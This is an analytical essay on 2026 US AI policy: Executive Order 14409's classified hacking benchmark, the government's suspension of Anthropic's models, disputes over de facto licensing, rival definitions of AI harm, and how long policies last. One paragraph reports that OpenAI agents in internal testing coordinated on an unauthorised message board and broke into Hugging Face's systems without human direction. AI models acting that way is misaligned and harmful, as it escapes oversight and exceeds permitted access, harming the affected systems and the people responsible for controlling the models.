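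The test is a classified "benchmarking process" that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. Officials must also set the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

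The procedure is a voluntary framework with three steps:

- A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
- If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government together choose the partners who will have early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

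A final clause states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period ends with release to trusted partners, a term the order never defines, although many news reports described it as a review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long a model may then stay with those partners, so a developer and the government could agree to keep it from the public indefinitely. It also sets no deadline for the NSA's decision and doesn't specify what happens if officials find a model too dangerous. Mitchell (2026) had reported in *SCOOP* on 20 May, citing people familiar with the draft, that the order would leave this last question for later.

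### Compared with the order of 2023

| Part of the definition | Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Executive Order 14409, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Models good at tasks that seriously threaten security; 10^26 FLOP as a stand-in | Models above a threshold of cyber capability |
| Harm | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks, especially on government and critical infrastructure |
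| Cause | Models that make attacks easier or deceive their operators | Attackers who use capable models to exploit flawed software |
| Remedy | Compulsory reports on training, security and test results | Voluntary early access, faster repairs, prosecution of hackers |
| Boundary | Published | Classified |

Trump's order directs an agency to build the capability test that Biden's drafters lacked. Such a test answers the main technical objections to compute thresholds because it can include a small distilled model that hacks well and exclude a huge one that doesn't. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the benchmark a "sturdier foundation for model review" than Biden's order.

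The benchmark is less convenient than a compute threshold, because a hacking test can only be run on a working model and outsiders can't check a score against a classified threshold. If the test questions were published, developers could train a model to do well or badly on them, and other countries might learn which methods of attack the NSA takes seriously. These are reasons to keep the questions secret, but they apply much less to the passing score.

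The Trump administration chose to focus on a narrower harm and wasn't simply rejecting Biden's list. Its own AI Action Plan had listed other weapons alongside cyberattacks, but the 2026 order mentions none of them. The order also moves the testing away from CAISI, which it doesn't mention, and gives CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, only a consultative role.

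The order's account of the cause must be inferred mainly from its remedies. It sets up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws, and directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Early access lets defenders find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tool. Project Glasswing worked the same way. In Deborah Stone's scheme, the cause is intentional, because the order attributes every harm to a human attacker.

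The July breakout of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems did not fit that account. It was a cyberattack, but no human directed it. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), two outside research groups reconstructed how roughly 1,200 AI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The models were still in internal testing, and the order arranges government access only as a developer prepares to share a model. A developer may ask for a determination earlier but doesn't have to.

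### Two interventions before the test existed

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Protect Democracy alleges that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic shut both models down for every customer.

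Fable 5 was the version that Anthropic had released to the public, with safeguards against its use for hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around these safeguards, which was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It says the flaws found this way were minor and that rival models could find them too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the warning apparently came from Amazon.

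The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export. But customers who query Fable never see its weights or code, and Commerce had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce could reply that foreign developers might copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but restricted nearly all foreigners. The essay notes that the Biden-era diffusion rule, which this administration had abandoned, would have created a clearer category for model weights.

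Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company did not keep these commitments.

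Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had expected to stagger the launch, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit the number to about 20. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said that in tests on two web browsers, the largest version had found bugs but had not built a complete working attack on its own. The company accepted the limits as a short-term step and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

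Neither intervention could have used the new definition, because the NSA's test was not due until August. Officials had named the category of models that worried them and were acting on it before they had decided how to identify the models in it.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Only the benchmark and threshold are classified, but an official told Axios that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast" the rest.

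Protect Democracy, a non-profit that monitors abuses of executive power, sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. It sought the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of participating companies and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not the classified threshold. Later that month the government released 132 pages, nearly all blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still unpublished in early December.

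Biden's order had drawn a similar lawsuit. In *AFPF v. Dept of Commerce* (2024), the conservative Americans for Prosperity Foundation sought records showing what law allowed the government to demand reports from AI developers. That group could read the reporting requirement it was challenging, including the 10^26 threshold, whereas Protect Democracy has to sue to find out what the rules are.

### Whether this is licensing

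The administration denies that it is licensing AI. After the signing, the White House said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). OpenAI also described its limited release as voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's case (Fortune, 2026).

Dean Ball, who had helped to propose early access, disagreed. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he called the result an involuntary licensing regime in practice and added that nobody, including the administration, knew how to qualify. From the opposite political camp, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that several steps together created such a regime, though no single step did. Once OpenAI had seen what happened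 to Anthropic, it could hardly treat a request as optional. The Center accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to one president holding that power without published rules or court review, because he could favour a company his family had invested in.

Anthropic took a similar position while obeying the order. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The James Madison Institute distrusts even a statutory process and warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whoever inherits it.

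The clause against licensing is narrower than either side suggests. It says only that section 3 doesn't authorise a licence requirement. It doesn't prohibit officials from requiring a licence under another law, and the letter of 12 June required one under export law. Just Security's article adds that the drafters had little choice about the clause, because the order cites no statute that would allow a permit system and courts would quickly have blocked one.

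For about four weeks, the government decided which customers could use the most advanced American models, so the critics' description is accurate for that period. Whether it is still accurate depends on what happens to a company that declines to take part, and no developer is publicly known to have declined.

### Where the order came from

The source who blamed "doomers" was attributing the idea to safety researchers, and some evidence supports this. The order uses their term, "frontier model", and their central proposal, that government should examine such models before release. CAISI's testing agreements had already established this practice, so Ball and Frazier could present early access as an extension of it. An administration that wanted to act quickly without passing a law could copy these existing ideas and practices. However, the order leaves out most of what safety researchers had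 warned about, and it gives the main role to a spy agency that already knew hacking tools were dangerous.

Mythos might have produced a similar order without them. Trump signed it eight weeks after Anthropic announced the model, and the order addresses only the danger that Mythos had brought to attention. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the model partly inspired the earlier draft. Treasury's large role also suggests that worry about banks mattered more than theories about advanced AI. Yet Mythos alarmed officials because Anthropic had tested it for dangerous abilities and held it back, as "Frontier AI Regulation" had recommended in 2023. If a less cautious company had released the model, the government might have learned of its abilities from an attack. It would probably have responded with repairs and prosecutions,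 as in the rest of the order, but not necessarily with a procedure for seeing the next model early.

Just Security's article instead treats the order as a continuation of the administration's approach. It describes a "Chokepoint State" that governs by controlling access to things companies need, and uses that control to reward allies and punish opponents. Undefined "trusted partners" and unpublished rules fit this description well, as does the administration's earlier treatment of Anthropic. In February the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to drop contract limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a federal judge found the label unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center.

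This account is weakest in explaining the cancelled ceremony. A president seeking new power over AI companies would not have turned this one down at the last moment, or cut his own period of access by two-thirds. Officials also showed on 12 June that they could take a model away from its users without the framework. A desire for discretion explains the secrecy and the handling of Anthropic much better than it explains why the NSA now has to measure how well a model can hack.

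## Rival accounts of the AI problem and what they say is left out

Executive Order 14409 narrowed the federal government's definition of the AI problem to hacking. Many AI researchers and campaigners think that even the longer lists of harms in earlier laws, which include weapons and loss of control, omit most of what is wrong. Their own definitions differ from the frontier account about the object and the cause as much as about the harm.

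### Four rival definitions

The oldest rival account concerns discrimination and surveillance by systems already in use. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after facial-recognition software wrongly matched him to a thief. Waging Nonviolence (2025) credits activists who rallied around his case with forcing cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology, but San Francisco had banned it eight months before the arrest. In 2019 researchers showed that a program American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care was passing over Black patients. The program used predicted costs as a measure of illness, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Such software is tiny compared with a chatbot, so no compute threshold would cover it.

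In a second account, the problem is the concentration of power in a few companies. Myers West writes in *Power and Governance in the Age of AI* that a handful of firms control the cloud computing, data and labour needed to build AI at scale, and have set the direction of the technology. Myers West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The institute's report *Artificial Power* adds that the pursuit of ever-larger models favours whoever already owns those resources.

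The third account is about children and jobs. Several families have sued the makers of companion chatbots, programs that act as a friend or romantic partner, after teenagers killed themselves. Workers fear losing their income, and many also fear that employers will treat them as replaceable.

On the fourth view, the problem is that people and organisations use AI too little. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* draws on an Ipsos survey of 3,727 British adults in mid-2025 and treats lack of trust as the main barrier to adoption. The same survey found that more than half of adults had used generative AI in the past year, which is fast uptake for a new technology. Similarly, the most common problem in the American strategies that Schiff studied was how to realise AI's benefits.

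| Account | Object | Harm | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and surveillance | Systems in use, of any size | Wrongful arrests, biased decisions, lost privacy | Biased data; careless or unjust use | Audits, rights of appeal, bans on some uses |
| Corporate power | The largest AI firms | Loss of public control over the technology and the economy | Ownership of computing power, data and infrastructure | Democratic control; limits on the firms |
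| Children | Companion chatbots and similar products | Dependence, self-harm, damaged relationships | Products designed to hold attention | Age limits and design duties |
| Jobs | AI that replaces workers | Lost income and dignity | Employers' choices | Labour protections; a share of the gains |
| Slow adoption | People and organisations that hold back | Lost growth and poorer services | Distrust | Measures to build trust |

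People can draw opposite conclusions from the same distrust of AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports a June 2026 poll of 2,055 British adults, which found that 42% deliberately limited their use of AI, mostly over privacy and security. Seventy per cent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. Someone worried about slow adoption would want to reassure these people, while Kate Devlin of King's College concluded that they need a real chance to refuse.

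### The case against the frontier definition

The fullest critique from the corporate-power side is "'Frontier AI,' Power, and the Public Interest", by Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues. It begins with the events of autumn 2023, when officials at Bletchley and in the G7 described a turning point in human history but produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and safety institutes with little power. Leslie and colleagues ask why, if the stakes were so high, the meetings did not change who controlled the technology. They think discussion of unforeseen capabilities and pre-release testing crowded out more basic questions about who sets the agenda for AI, who decides where and how it is used, and who benefits. In their view, an adequate response would treat AI as a global public utility under democratic control, with affected communities helping to set its direction.

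The frontier definition gives companies an unusual role because, if the danger lies in what an unreleased model can do, the developer's own staff know the most about it. Scott (2026) warns that the government-backed management of the most advanced AI proposed in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter, could make a small circle of companies "indispensable to defining the dangers" and to writing the rules that restrain them. Stilgoe's 2023 complaint about OpenAI and the word "frontier" expressed the same suspicion. The public also had little part in the discussion. Before the Bletchley summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, noted that the invitation covered governments, leading companies and experts, and argued that decisions about AI would lack legitimacy without the people it affects.

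Writers on race and AI make a different objection, that the definition ranks some victims above others. Silva and Oduro (2026) argue in *Whose Safety?* that the scope of "safety" determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. They take the argument from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who held that modern Western thought treats white, prosperous people as if they stood for all humanity. Some advocates have ranked the harms openly. When asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter".

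The published safety frameworks of AI companies reflect this ranking. They set thresholds for help with weapons, for cyberattacks and for loss of control, and require new safeguards when a model crosses one. According to Silva and Oduro, most have no threshold for discrimination, with Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. A developer may therefore have to hold back a model that could help a terrorist, while nothing in its framework applies to a model that consistently rates Black job applicants lower.

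Silva and Oduro also analysed 69,290 papers that ten major conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, using a language model to classify each by its title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total, overtaking ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11% mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

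The growth of safety research is a solid finding, but the method partly determines the figures on race. Each paper could belong to only one category. Ethics included discrimination by definition, while safety covered misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, so a paper mainly about racial bias would normally count as ethics. Silva and Oduro would answer that this is their point, since they took the definition of safety from the institutions that use it. In that case, the count illustrates how the definition works more than it tests whether the definition causes neglect. A less circular result is that only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

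### Separate laws for separate harms

Defenders of the frontier definition can reply that no law has to cover everything. Aviation safety rules don't deal with discrimination by airlines, and few people would say they distract from it. Defenders can also point to California, which passed SB 53 on catastrophic risk and SB 243 on companion chatbots in the same 2025 session, and to the EU, whose AI Act covers both biased hiring software and the most powerful models.

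Leaving other problems to separate laws works well for discrimination and child safety, where the remedies can operate side by side. It works less well for corporate power, where the remedies can conflict. A licensing system that only rich companies can satisfy might reduce the chance of a catastrophe while entrenching those companies. Revenue tests that exempt small firms soften this effect but do not affect the largest companies' control of computing power. A separate law also cannot fix slow adoption if the supposed cause is too much regulation.

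Critics also point out that separate laws still compete for staff, money and legislative time. Their claim that attention to catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms became prominent in June 2023, when a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, which quotes the editorial, notes that critics wanted to push the existential question aside or into the distant future and focus on immediate risks.

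### Testing the claim of distraction

The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 and registered their hypotheses beforehand. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 3,000 split equally between Britain and the United States, and the third 4,800 Americans.

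Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, depending on their group. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later studies also asked how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

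The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study that concern rose by 0.18 points, though the effect was weaker in the third. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they read.

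In one contrary result from the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.051), and the larger third study did not reproduce it.

The experiments are strong evidence that alarming headlines don't make readers stop caring about bias. But readers can rate every problem as serious, whereas a parliamentary committee has limited time and must choose which problems to examine. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

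The evidence from institutions is mixed. The British AI Security Institute and the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report both dropped bias, and the EU postponed its rules on hiring software but not those on systemic risk. These changes fit the critics' account, but they also have other explanations, such as late technical standards in the EU or a wish to please the US government. Fairness and related concerns were also already a small share of the problems in Schiff's American documents, all from before 2021, so officials were neglecting these harms earlier and can hardly have been distracted from them later. A proper test would compare the staff and money that governments gave each problem before and after 2023.

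### What moves the public

Two recent studies examined which AI harms make people want to act. The first, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so a typical respondent saw each message three or four times.

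Among the themes, jobs ranked first, children second, and weapons of mass destruction in the middle. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This method forces respondents to choose, so they can't call everything important. Its scores show how strong each message was compared with the others, but not how strong any of them was in itself, so all 18 messages might have been persuasive, or none of them. Respondents also reported what they found compelling without having to act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They wanted to find messages that would mobilise people, so they had a practical reason to get the answer right, but they also had a view about what it would be.

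The second study measured action more directly. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest movements, published a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, then the Lab measured how willing they were to act. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab had planned eight groups and about 1,600 people, and listed signing a petition and joining a campaign among the actions it would record.

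Environmental harm scored 100 on the Lab's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

The score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab scaled its results to the strongest harm. If so, extinction's score of 14 is relative to the other harms and doesn't mean that 14% of people would act on it. The finding about anger is a correlation, since the Lab could randomly assign what people read but not how they felt. Timing also mattered, as anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during the week when xAI's chatbot Grok was in the news for producing sexualised images of real people. The Lab had warned in its proposal that messages that work in an experiment may not work outside one.

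The two studies agree about extinction but less about other issues. Jobs ranked first in the American study and well behind the environment in the British one, though the American study tested no environmental messages. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility, which suggests why worry about jobs may lead to little action. The issues that frighten people may also not be the ones that move them to act. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, other research by Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

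Trippenbach and colleagues use three findings from general psychology to explain why extinction performed poorly in the message test. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. The test did not examine any of these explanations. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample because it did affect public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that millions of viewers at the time remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

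How a writer presents the danger also matters. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Every story about AI risk raised concern, but stories with an identifiable victim raised it significantly more than statistical ones. A one-line message about extinction has no such victim, so the message test may understate the effect of a longer account.

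### Officials and voters

The account that most shaped laws and summits is thus close to the one that moves the public least. This is puzzling partly because the two are treated as identical. None of the laws described here mentions extinction. Most of them list weapons of mass destruction, which did noticeably better than extinction in the American test, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

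The way safety researchers worked explains the rest. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an "inside game" of working from jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks. This approach depends on persuading a small number of people, whose work often includes dealing with rare disasters. ControlAI, a group that warns about extinction, used a team of three to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to support AI safety measures. PauseAI, which also campaigns on extinction, helped to organise what was then Britain's largest AI protest in February 2026. About 300 people came, and many of them were worried about art, jobs or data centres instead.

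Low public interest probably helped, since few voters had heard of the 10^26 threshold and so few objected to it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that experts, companies and institutions have the most influence over issues that voters rank low. In their own 2025 survey of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment.

### When AI becomes an election issue

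That protection is disappearing. More than 800 community groups in 49 American states now oppose data centres, mainly over water, electricity bills and noise. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans did not want one nearby. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* argues that AI has become a political question about who controls the infrastructure, and that the industry is spending on campaigns in response. In Britain, Pull The Plug called a march for 5 December 2026 against "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI". Its appeal lists misinformation, surveillance, stolen creative work and environmental damage, but not extinction.

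Public support has already helped laws that protect children. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal Britain's Online Safety Act, which makes platforms protect users from harmful content, but Parliament debated repeal and rejected it. In 2026 the government extended the act to AI chatbots and took a new power to restrict children's access to whole categories of online service. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, based on a survey of 2,911 British adults in December 2025, found that voters in the seats that decide elections held stronger views than others on children's safety. In Washington, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed banning AI companions for minors. The federal attempts to override state AI laws repeatedly exempted child safety but never catastrophic risk, which suggests politicians already know which protections voters would defend.

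Worry about AI's effect on jobs is widespread but has been harder to turn into law. It may instead strengthen the account of AI as a problem of corporate power. In June 2026 President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders, who agree on little, each proposed that the American public own a share of AI companies.

More attention to AI would not necessarily increase pressure for regulation. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on work and substantial demand for government action, but also that politicising AI reduced its potential to mobilise people. If one party makes catastrophic risk its cause, supporters of the other may turn against laws they had previously ignored.

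Campaigners are therefore trying to join the accounts together. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with all of them. It began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, moved on to the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face, and ended with catastrophe. That incident may have given listeners the kind of real example that viewers of *The Day After* already had. However, focus groups are small, and agreeing with a message does not mean someone will vote on it.

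It is also easier to combine the accounts in a speech than in a statute. Incident reports and outside audits could serve both child safety and catastrophic risk, but a compute threshold could not, because a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide may run on a small, cheap model. Legislators who start from that harm would have no reason to ask whether training the model took 10^26 operations.

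## Whether definitions outlast policies, and whether they needed safety researchers

The 10^26 threshold has outlived the executive order that first gave it official standing, but this doesn't show how much difference safety researchers made by proposing it. Even a definition that lasts for decades can owe little to the people who proposed it, if someone else was about to propose a similar one. Policymakers can also drop a definition after the next election even if nobody else would have thought of it.

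A study of American referendums shows why survival and influence need to be measured separately. According to Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), the Stanford economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 state policies on which voters had split almost evenly since 1900. He compared those that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed, since luck largely decided the result. *How long do policy changes matter* reports that just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force a century later. Just under 40% of those that narrowly failed were also in force, because their supporters had tried again. Passing therefore raised a policy's chances of being in force by about 40 percentage points, and roughly half of the surviving policies that had passed would probably have become law anyway.

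### How long laws last

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik examined why some celebrated American reforms endure while opponents quietly undo others. His cases included airline deregulation, emissions trading and taxes, and he found that lasting reforms break up the old alliance of interests and create a new one. Once Congress stopped setting air fares and routes, airlines rebuilt their networks, so returning to the old rules would have cost them a great deal. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes, but the lobbies that wanted them remained, and Congress gradually reopened them.

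Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, points out that Patashnik chose to study reforms that served the general public and had no powerful group behind them. Rules on catastrophic AI risk are of this kind, because everyone gains a little safety and a few companies pay for it. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that policies with scattered beneficiaries and concentrated costs are likely to run into trouble.

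He also cited a study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that a federal programme has a 4% to 5% chance of changing or ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programmes change or end within the decade. Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) describes similar work by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who examined 111 notable repeals between 1877 and 2012. They found that the risk of repeal rises for about ten years after a law passes and then drops sharply, and that laws passed by one party alone are more likely to be repealed. The EU's AI Act will be ten years old in 2034, and California's SB 53 in 2035.

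Patashnik and Freitas-Groff disagree about why policies last. Patashnik thinks a law survives by creating a group of people with a stake in it. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies create their own support, and thinks they last mainly because people stop paying attention. His view implies that AI laws are poorly placed to last, since public interest in AI is growing, and he found that policies that affected more people or drew more news coverage persisted less. He also found signs that when the terms are negotiable, a defeated policy often returns in a weaker form, as SB 1047 did with SB 53.

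### Why a definition may outlast its law

Repealing a law ends the duties it imposes, but its wording stays on the public record, where a legislator in another state can quickly copy it when the next policy window opens.

Routine also preserves definitions. In *此安全非彼安全*, an essay on Chinese technical vocabulary, Zhao (2026) draws on Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's research on classification systems. Once categories enter an organisation's forms, databases and checklists, they shape what its staff notice and record. A company that has hired people to test for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control will keep producing results under those headings, whichever party governs. The salaries and procedures this testing requires are also the kind of investment Patashnik thinks protects a policy.

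Other forces can weaken a definition. Voters may come to associate it with one party, and Patashnik observed that Republicans found it hard to support even policies they had once liked after those policies acquired a Democratic label. A word can also stay in use after it loses its original meaning. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes how "safety" means different things to different groups and merges with national security when the subject is China. Officials can also replace the definition, as the Trump administration did when it adopted a test of hacking ability.

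Policies often survive in part. Patashnik's example is the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which Republicans fought for a decade. It still stops insurers from charging sick people more, a rule that was popular from the start, but Congress removed the penalty for going without insurance and several of the cost controls that economists considered most important. The American frontier AI laws lost their most burdensome remedies in much the same way.

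### Banks that stopped being "systemic"

American bank regulation is an example of a category that survived while its boundary moved. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, Congress wanted to prevent the failure of one large bank from bringing down others. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets, including regular stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. The act also let a council of regulators designate other financial firms as "systemically important".

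Smaller banks objected to the level of the threshold more than to the idea behind it. A lender with $60 billion in assets could plausibly argue that its failure would endanger nobody else. On 24 May 2018 President Trump signed a law that raised the threshold to $250 billion. JD Supra's *First Major Dodd-Frank Reform Bill* calls this change the law's hallmark. The table follows the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (S. 2155)* (2018).

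| Bank's assets | From 2010 | From 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion to $100 billion | Stricter standards | Only the duty to have a risk committee |
| $100 billion to $250 billion | Stricter standards | Stress tests run by the regulator; other standards if the Federal Reserve chooses |
| Over $250 billion, or globally important | Stricter standards | Stricter standards |

The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress did not change the council's power over other firms. Someone searching the law for the word "systemic" would have concluded that little had changed.

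Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, so most of the stricter standards no longer applied to it automatically. Regulators still invoked an emergency exception for systemic risk to protect all its depositors. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first. He also found that supervision was weak and that the looser rules had made it worse, according to an encyclopaedia entry on the 2018 law, *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act*.

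Bank size thresholds are changing again. American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* describes four current categories, with eight globally important banks in the top one and the lightest rules starting at $100 billion. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision said it was updating its thresholds to account for growth and inflation (Roland (2026), in *US Fed updating regulatory, supervisory thresholds, Bowman says*). An analyst quoted by Banking Dive calculated that adjusting them for growth in national output since 2018 would raise the $250 billion threshold to between $350 billion and $370 billion. He also thought that one bank had been selling assets to stay below the higher $700 billion threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* calls such distortions "cliff" effects, and a developer that planned a training run to finish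 just under 10^26 FLOP would be responding to the same incentive.

Inflation and growth make a bank of a given size less important over time, so raising the size threshold in line with national output keeps roughly the same kind of bank above it. But better algorithms make a model trained with a given amount of compute more capable over time, so legislators who raised a compute threshold in the same way would exempt models more capable than those the law first covered.

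### The ozone layer

Peter Haas, who set out the conditions for an epistemic community, used ozone protection as a leading example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, release chlorine high in the atmosphere. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but official interest faded under a new administration that disliked regulation.

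Haas argued in 1992 that atmospheric scientists and their allies in American agencies and the UN Environment Programme sustained this account and brought it into international negotiations. In Montreal in 1987, governments agreed to cut CFCs by half. By the end of 1992, they had agreed that rich countries would stop producing them almost entirely by 1996. The remedy became stricter, but the object, harm and cause stayed the same.

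Ozone scientists could test their theory by measurement. In 1987 a research aircraft flew into the ozone hole over Antarctica and found that ozone fell where a chlorine compound rose, as the theory predicted. AI safety researchers don't yet have a comparable test for forecasts about loss of control, although the incidents of 2026 have made parts of their account easier to examine. The ozone case also provides little evidence about whether experts can defeat a united industry, because DuPont, the largest CFC producer, expected to sell substitutes.

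In 2016 governments extended the treaty to a family of replacement gases that warm the climate but do almost no damage to ozone. An instrument constituency, as Voß and Simons would call it, had a tool that worked and applied it to a new problem.

### Kingdon's warning about origins

John Kingdon tried to trace proposals to their sources and gave up, because every source had an earlier one. SuperSummary's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* describes this as an infinite regress. Credit for the 10^26 threshold is likewise shared with earlier sources. Before the July 2023 white paper, Epoch AI had collected figures on the compute used to train hundreds of models, and OpenAI had published a similar analysis in 2018. Long before that, American export controls had sorted computers by operations per second, and officials had repeatedly raised the limit as ordinary machines improved.

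Kingdon also thought that new proposals mostly recombine old ones, in a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*. The page *John W. Kingdon* quotes his conclusion that "the climate in government" explains an idea's success more than its source does. Being first to propose an idea is therefore poor evidence of influence. Crediting a particular group requires judging what officials would have written, and when, without that group.

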